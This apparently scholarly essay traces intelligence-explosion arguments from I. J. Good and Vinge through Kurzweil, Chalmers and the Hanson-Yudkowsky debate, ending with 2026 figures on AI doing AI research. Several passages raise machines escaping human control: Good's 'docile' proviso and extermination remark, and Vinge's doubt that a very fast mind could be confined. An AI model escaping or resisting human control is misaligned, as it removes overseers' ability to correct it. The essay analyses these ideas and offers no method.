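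## Good, Vinge and the later theses compared with the early ones, 1962 to 2026

Lem had a fictional computer explain how it raised its own intelligence. More than twenty years earlier, I. J. Good had argued in earnest that real computers would do the same. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war, gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in New York State in December 1958, which IBM issued the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good (1959) wrote that once there is a good enough machine, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

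The best-known version of the thesis is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and revised it slightly in May 1964. Most of the paper is about how a brain might store memories and meanings, and the argument for an "intelligence explosion" takes up a single paragraph.

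### Good's argument in four premises

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. Each gain in intelligence raises the ability to design machines, and by enough to outrun the rising difficulty of the next improvement.
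4. The machine is willing to design successors, and it gets the materials to build them.

Good concludes that machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Good defended the first premise at length but was wrong about the date. In 1958 he expected a really useful artificial brain in 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1988. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he guessed 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. Being wrong about the date doesn't refute the rest of his argument.

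Good also thought that the step from human intelligence to ultraintelligence would be cheap. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that it made no sense to build a machine as clever as a man, because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no source for the factor of two. In 1962 he had said that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, but that a machine matching the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than one matching an ordinary baby. This is plausible if Newton's brain was made much like everyone else's, but it doesn't show that a machine far above Newton's level would be cheap too.

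On the fourth premise, Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

### Whether design ability outruns difficulty

The third premise is the weakest, and Good never states it. Its first step does follow from the second premise. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, which includes itself. But its successor faces a harder problem, since the first machine has already made the improvements that were easiest to find.

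A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose the first doubling of design ability takes two years, and a machine with twice the ability does design work twice as fast. The result depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 year | 0.5 years | 4.0 years | After 4 years |
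| 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 7.5 years | After 8 years |
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | None |
| 3 times | 3 years | 4.5 years | 227 years | None |

If each doubling of machine intelligence takes twice as much work as the last, and the machines' research speed doubles with their intelligence, growth is exponential. If the factor is less than two, growth reaches a singularity in finite time. If it is more than two, the machines keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on this factor, which he didn't estimate.

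Computer chips give a rough idea of how much harder each improvement is than the last. Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers after some twenty doublings, which means each doubling took only about 15 percent more work than the one before. That is far below a factor of two, which seems to support Good's argument. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make its user twice as able a designer. If every doubling made design work only 10 percent faster, the intervals between doublings would still lengthen. The argument therefore depends on how much faster design becomes as machines improve, which may well differ between chips, software and later technologies.

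Good came closest to the problem in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, the main hope for an explosion would lie with "specially bred men and women", but he considered it "odds on" that there is no ceiling. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as a business can when it grows too large. That is close to the barriers Lem later gave Golem, but Good thought there were better explanations for why people aren't cleverer, for example that a larger head would make them top-heavy.

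An associate editor of the anthology objected, in square brackets at the end of Good's essay, that some problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research, though many readers will think that field has made no progress because there is nothing to find. The general point is still sound, and there will be no intelligence explosion if designing better minds turns out to be such a problem.

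### What the machine would be worth

An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, on building one. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the expense.

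But Good also wrote that the sign of the value was uncertain, since the human race might become redundant. If the machine could be worth minus a megakeynes, a tiny chance of success is no longer enough to justify building it, and one has to know whether success is more likely than disaster. Good seems to have changed his mind about which was more likely. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building the machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

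### What Good added to the earlier writers

Campbell only assumed that a machine could improve itself, while Good gave a reason, which is that designing machines is a kind of thinking. Turing's machines outstrip people but don't design other machines. Von Neumann's constructor needed somebody to write its plans. Good's machine writes the plans itself, though Good says almost nothing about how the new machine gets built.

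Ulam's sentence gives no cause for the approaching singularity beyond accelerating technology. The cause in *Brain Wave* acts only once, whereas Good's can repeat. Good also expected people and machines to do the best work together until an ultraintelligent machine arrived, much as Licklider had proposed. He recalled Max Newman telling him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper".

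Good didn't claim to be the first to make this point. He found it curious that people made it so seldom outside science fiction, and thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He didn't name the stories he had read.

Lem wrote the *Summa* in 1963, between Good's first draft and his revision, and neither could have seen the other's text. Good described the loop earlier, in his 1959 lecture, and he also cites a book review he wrote in 1951 for the same point. Lem treated control more thoroughly, as his example of the regulator shows, while Good relied on the machine's docility.

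### Vinge and the black hole

Vinge came to the subject as a fiction writer. In March 1966, Campbell printed his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer, in *Analog* (formerly *Astounding*). The obvious sequel would be about the first human with such a link. Vinge once tried something similar, and he says that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints his account.

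Vinge concluded from this that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that one television comedy had shown a senile superman. Campbell had not always followed his own advice, since F-2 narrates *The Last Evolution*, but he hardly ever let the reader follow its reasoning.

Campbell's remark is about writing a character from the inside. An author might still guess some of what a superhuman mind would achieve, as a spectator can guess that Deep Blue will win. Vinge went further and concluded that everyone would face the writer's difficulty once such minds existed.

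Vinge first published the idea of the Singularity in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

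Vinge's comparison is to a singularity in physics, whereas Ulam's phrase came from complex analysis. Vinge's claim that people will need new models corresponds to the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity break down and physicists would need a new theory even if they could look inside. His claim that people can't see what is coming corresponds to the event horizon, which lies further out and lets no signal escape. The comparison combines the two, but a horizon can also hide ordinary events that need no new theory.

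### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Ten years later Vinge gave the thesis its full form in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Singularity*, lists four ways in which technology might produce minds greater than human ones:

- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman mind.
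- The link between a person and a computer may become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.

Good had relied mainly on the first route, with selective breeding as a fallback. Anderson had covered selective breeding in "Genius" and the link to a computer in "Kings Who Die". The network with its users has no real counterpart in the earlier works. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but that is justified only if the routes can fail independently. By his own account, the first three depend on better hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, all three would stall. He later told Lightspeed that there were at least five paths and that they would probably mix.

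Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such minds drive progress, they will create still greater ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Machines that run such simulations faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals.

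The analogy shows that one change in how minds work sped things up enormously, but not that the speed-up repeats. Humans have had roughly the same brains for tens of thousands of years, and for most of that time they didn't use them to build better ones. Vinge also calls the process an "exponential runaway", but if each generation takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, growth is faster than exponential.

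Vinge distinguished more carefully between speed and quality. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weakly" superhuman. At a million times human speed, a week would give it some 19,000 years to think, and Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a mind locked up. "Strong" superhumanity is a difference in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight, and evidently thought it wouldn't. Anderson's rabbit had the same problem, since it needed more than extra time to open its trap.

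Vinge had hoped that linking people to computers, which he called "intelligence amplification", would be safer than building minds from scratch. He ended up unsure, because amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and a mind with an evolutionary history of deadly competition could be worse than one without it. He also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Such teams did well for some years, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

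### How much of the future is hidden

In a conversation with the writer Kevin Kelly that Elon University quotes, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable" past the singularity. This is the strong version of his school's view, and he departs from it in his 1993 essay. There he expects superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and perhaps to keep near-human minds for lowly jobs. He regards some of these as essential features of the new era, so he evidently thought some facts about it could be known.

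SF Encyclopedia reports a different doubt, that life with the internet and mobile phones is already beyond anything earlier cultures could have predicted. If ordinary progress makes the future just as hard to predict, superhuman minds aren't needed to explain the unpredictability. Von Neumann had said in 1955 that nobody could foresee the political effects of new technology. Vinge could answer that a visitor from 1900 could come to understand a mobile phone in a few weeks, but a dog never could, however much we explained.

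Vinge also described what the world would look like if he were wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work it needed. There would be very powerful machines and a golden age of a sort, but progress would end. Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors side by side and total computing power kept growing. In a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", Vinge returned to the possibility that he was wrong.

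Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage in business, war or even art that a ban would only let someone else make the advance first. Von Neumann had rejected a ban partly because useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate. Vinge's argument from competition is weaker where rivals can check on each other, as nuclear powers have done under arms treaties.

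### Who read whom

Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence in full and writes that von Neumann appears to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". He is probably right. Vinge considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, so Ulam's singularity does not qualify by Vinge's standard. Without such intellect, Vinge thinks there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb.

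It is also uncertain whether Ulam influenced Vinge. Vinge's 1983 piece compares history with a black hole, but he is not known to have quoted Ulam until ten years later. He may already have known Ulam's sentence in 1983, or he may have found it after settling on the word "singularity".

Vinge also quotes Good, and says that Good captured the "essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that such a machine would no more be a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits. His criticism of Good is a little unfair, because Good considers whether the human race will become redundant in the same paper Vinge quotes, and mentions extermination in his 1959 lecture. But Good treated control of the machine as a proviso, while Vinge treats the lack of control as the main point.

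The works that Good and Vinge cite give the following picture.

| Earlier writer | Good, 1959 to 1965 | Vinge, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Cited in 1962, for the 1950 paper | Not cited |
| Von Neumann | Cited in 1959, on unreliable parts | Named through Ulam |
| Ashby | Cited in 1959 and 1965 | Not cited |
| Ulam | Not cited | Quoted |
| Anderson | Not cited | "Kings Who Die" only |
| Lem | Not cited | Not cited |

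Vinge cites "Kings Who Die" once, next to his own "Bookworm, Run!", as an example of science fiction's old dream of connecting brains directly to computers, not of the singularity itself. In the *Whole Earth Review* version, *Technological Singularity*, the story appears only in a list of other sources at the end. Vinge doesn't mention *Brain Wave*, which is much closer to his thesis, in either version. Anderson therefore influenced him on only one route to superhuman intelligence, if at all.

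It is easy to explain why Vinge didn't cite Lem's *Summa*, which had no full English translation until 2013. *Golem XIV* had been available in English since 1984, so he could have read it even though he didn't cite it. A writer can also be influenced by an idea without being able to cite its source. Vinge remembered hearing in the 1960s of Good's rule to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but couldn't find where Good had written it.

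The similarities between Lem and Good more likely come from a common source, such as Ashby, whom both had read, than from contact between them. The one clear personal link between the early stories and the later thesis is Campbell, who edited both Anderson and Vinge.

### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), returned to something like Ulam's version. He starts from the acceleration of technology in general, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, and treats machine intelligence as one result of it. He argues that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, but a new one takes over before the old one levels off, so the overall trend stays exponential. He dates the singularity to 2045.

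Kurzweil also claimed that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure depends on his assumption that the rate doubles every ten years. If the rate grows continuously, the total is about 14,800 years. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20,460, which is probably how he got his number. Both totals are finite, and the curve has no special point at 2045. He chose that year because he calculated that the machine intelligence produced in it would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence of his day.

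Kurzweil kept Ulam's idea of acceleration and added measurements, mainly of how much computing a dollar buys. He largely dropped the prediction horizon, since he describes the 2030s and 2040s in some detail. He also replaced the contest between people and machines with a merger of the two, as in "Kings Who Die". His argument is weakest where it assumes that each technology will have a successor in time. Lem would have asked who finds that successor, and the history of vacuum tubes and transistors shows only that someone always has so far.

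### Chalmers's premises

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers returns to Good in *The Singularity* (2010) and quotes his paragraph near the beginning. He restates Good's argument using three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at the human level, AI+ is above the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to continue.

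For the second step, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can improve to get better results. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't refine the process to produce minds far above their own. This argument answers Bowden better than Good's factor of two does.

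The third step needs the premise that Good left out. Chalmers states it as a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation after the first is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. The thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes. At ten years each, reaching the 49th would take almost five centuries, and "explosion" would hardly describe the process.

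Chalmers kept Good's loop but dropped Good's date, his certainty and his confidence that a docile machine would explain how to control it. His argument does not need Kurzweil's general acceleration, since the loop could start in a world whose technology was advancing at a steady rate.

The next table compares the main claims.

| Author | Cause of the break | Self-improvement loop | Prediction horizon | Date |
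|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, 1954 | Outside event | No | Partial | None |
| Ulam, 1958 | Accelerating technology | No | Possibly implied | None |
| Good, 1965 | Machines that design machines | Yes | Mentioned in passing | Probably before 2001 |
| Lem's Golem, 1981 | A machine that rebuilds itself | Yes, with barriers | Partial | None for real machines |
| Vinge, 1993 | Any mind above the human level | Yes | Yes | 2005 to 2030 |
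| Kurzweil, 2005 | Accelerating technology | As one part | Largely dropped | 2045 |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Machines that design machines | Yes | Not needed | Within centuries |

### One machine against a whole industry

Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of people design a computer, with tools and parts from thousands more. A machine could surpass each of them without surpassing all of them together. Suppose the machine does the work of a hundred of the best designers and the industry already employs 100,000. It then adds a tenth of a percent to the workforce, too little to cause an intelligence explosion.

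The economist Robin Hanson developed an objection of this kind in his exchange with Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson holds that progress comes from many small improvements in different places, which firms buy and copy from one another, so a project working alone to improve a machine would fall behind the rest of the world. He doesn't deny that machines could make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubts that one of them would get far ahead of everyone else.

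Yudkowsky replied that the steady pace of past progress is a poor guide to future progress, because the same kind of human brain did all the work. Investment improved the tools and knowledge people used, but not the brains themselves. Once a program can improve its own ability to make improvements, the old relation between effort and results may no longer hold.

Good had the beginnings of another reply. In 1959 he expected only a short time between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". In 1962 he pointed out that machines could communicate so closely that they would act as one, while human committees depend on slow speech. A thousand copies of the machine in the example would match the whole industry. Good allowed $100 million for one machine in 1959, so a thousand would cost $100 billion, a large but possible sum.

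These replies answer the objection that a machine is only one worker. They don't settle whether a single project would pull ahead, since Hanson's other firms can buy copies too. Copies also share blind spots, so a thousand may be much less useful than a thousand different experts.

### What has been measured of Good's loop

AI systems now do part of the work of making better AI systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude does this work under human supervision. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading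 the work.

Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration, perhaps because machines did too small a share of the work. If they did 26 percent of it instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, they would have to do half of it instantly. This estimate is rough, because a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time, and Claude presumably speeds up some of the work that people lead. The figure for code is an even poorer guide to speed, since writing code is only one part of research and people still have to decide what to try and wait for the experiments to finish.

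OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had reached the level of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

There is less independent evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the agents' judgement lags behind their technical skill.

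If a runaway self-improvement loop were already under way, the rate of improvement should be rising. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of AI ability. It reports that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, but since then the score has climbed at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. The index's units are arbitrary, so a steady climb doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily. Spending on computers has also risen sharply over the same period, so some of the gain would have come even if AI had not contributed to its own development.

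Good expected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size, so people would have little time to adapt. That part of his forecast looks wrong, because machines are already useful to the people designing their successors, and those people still do most of the work that determines how soon those successors arrive.
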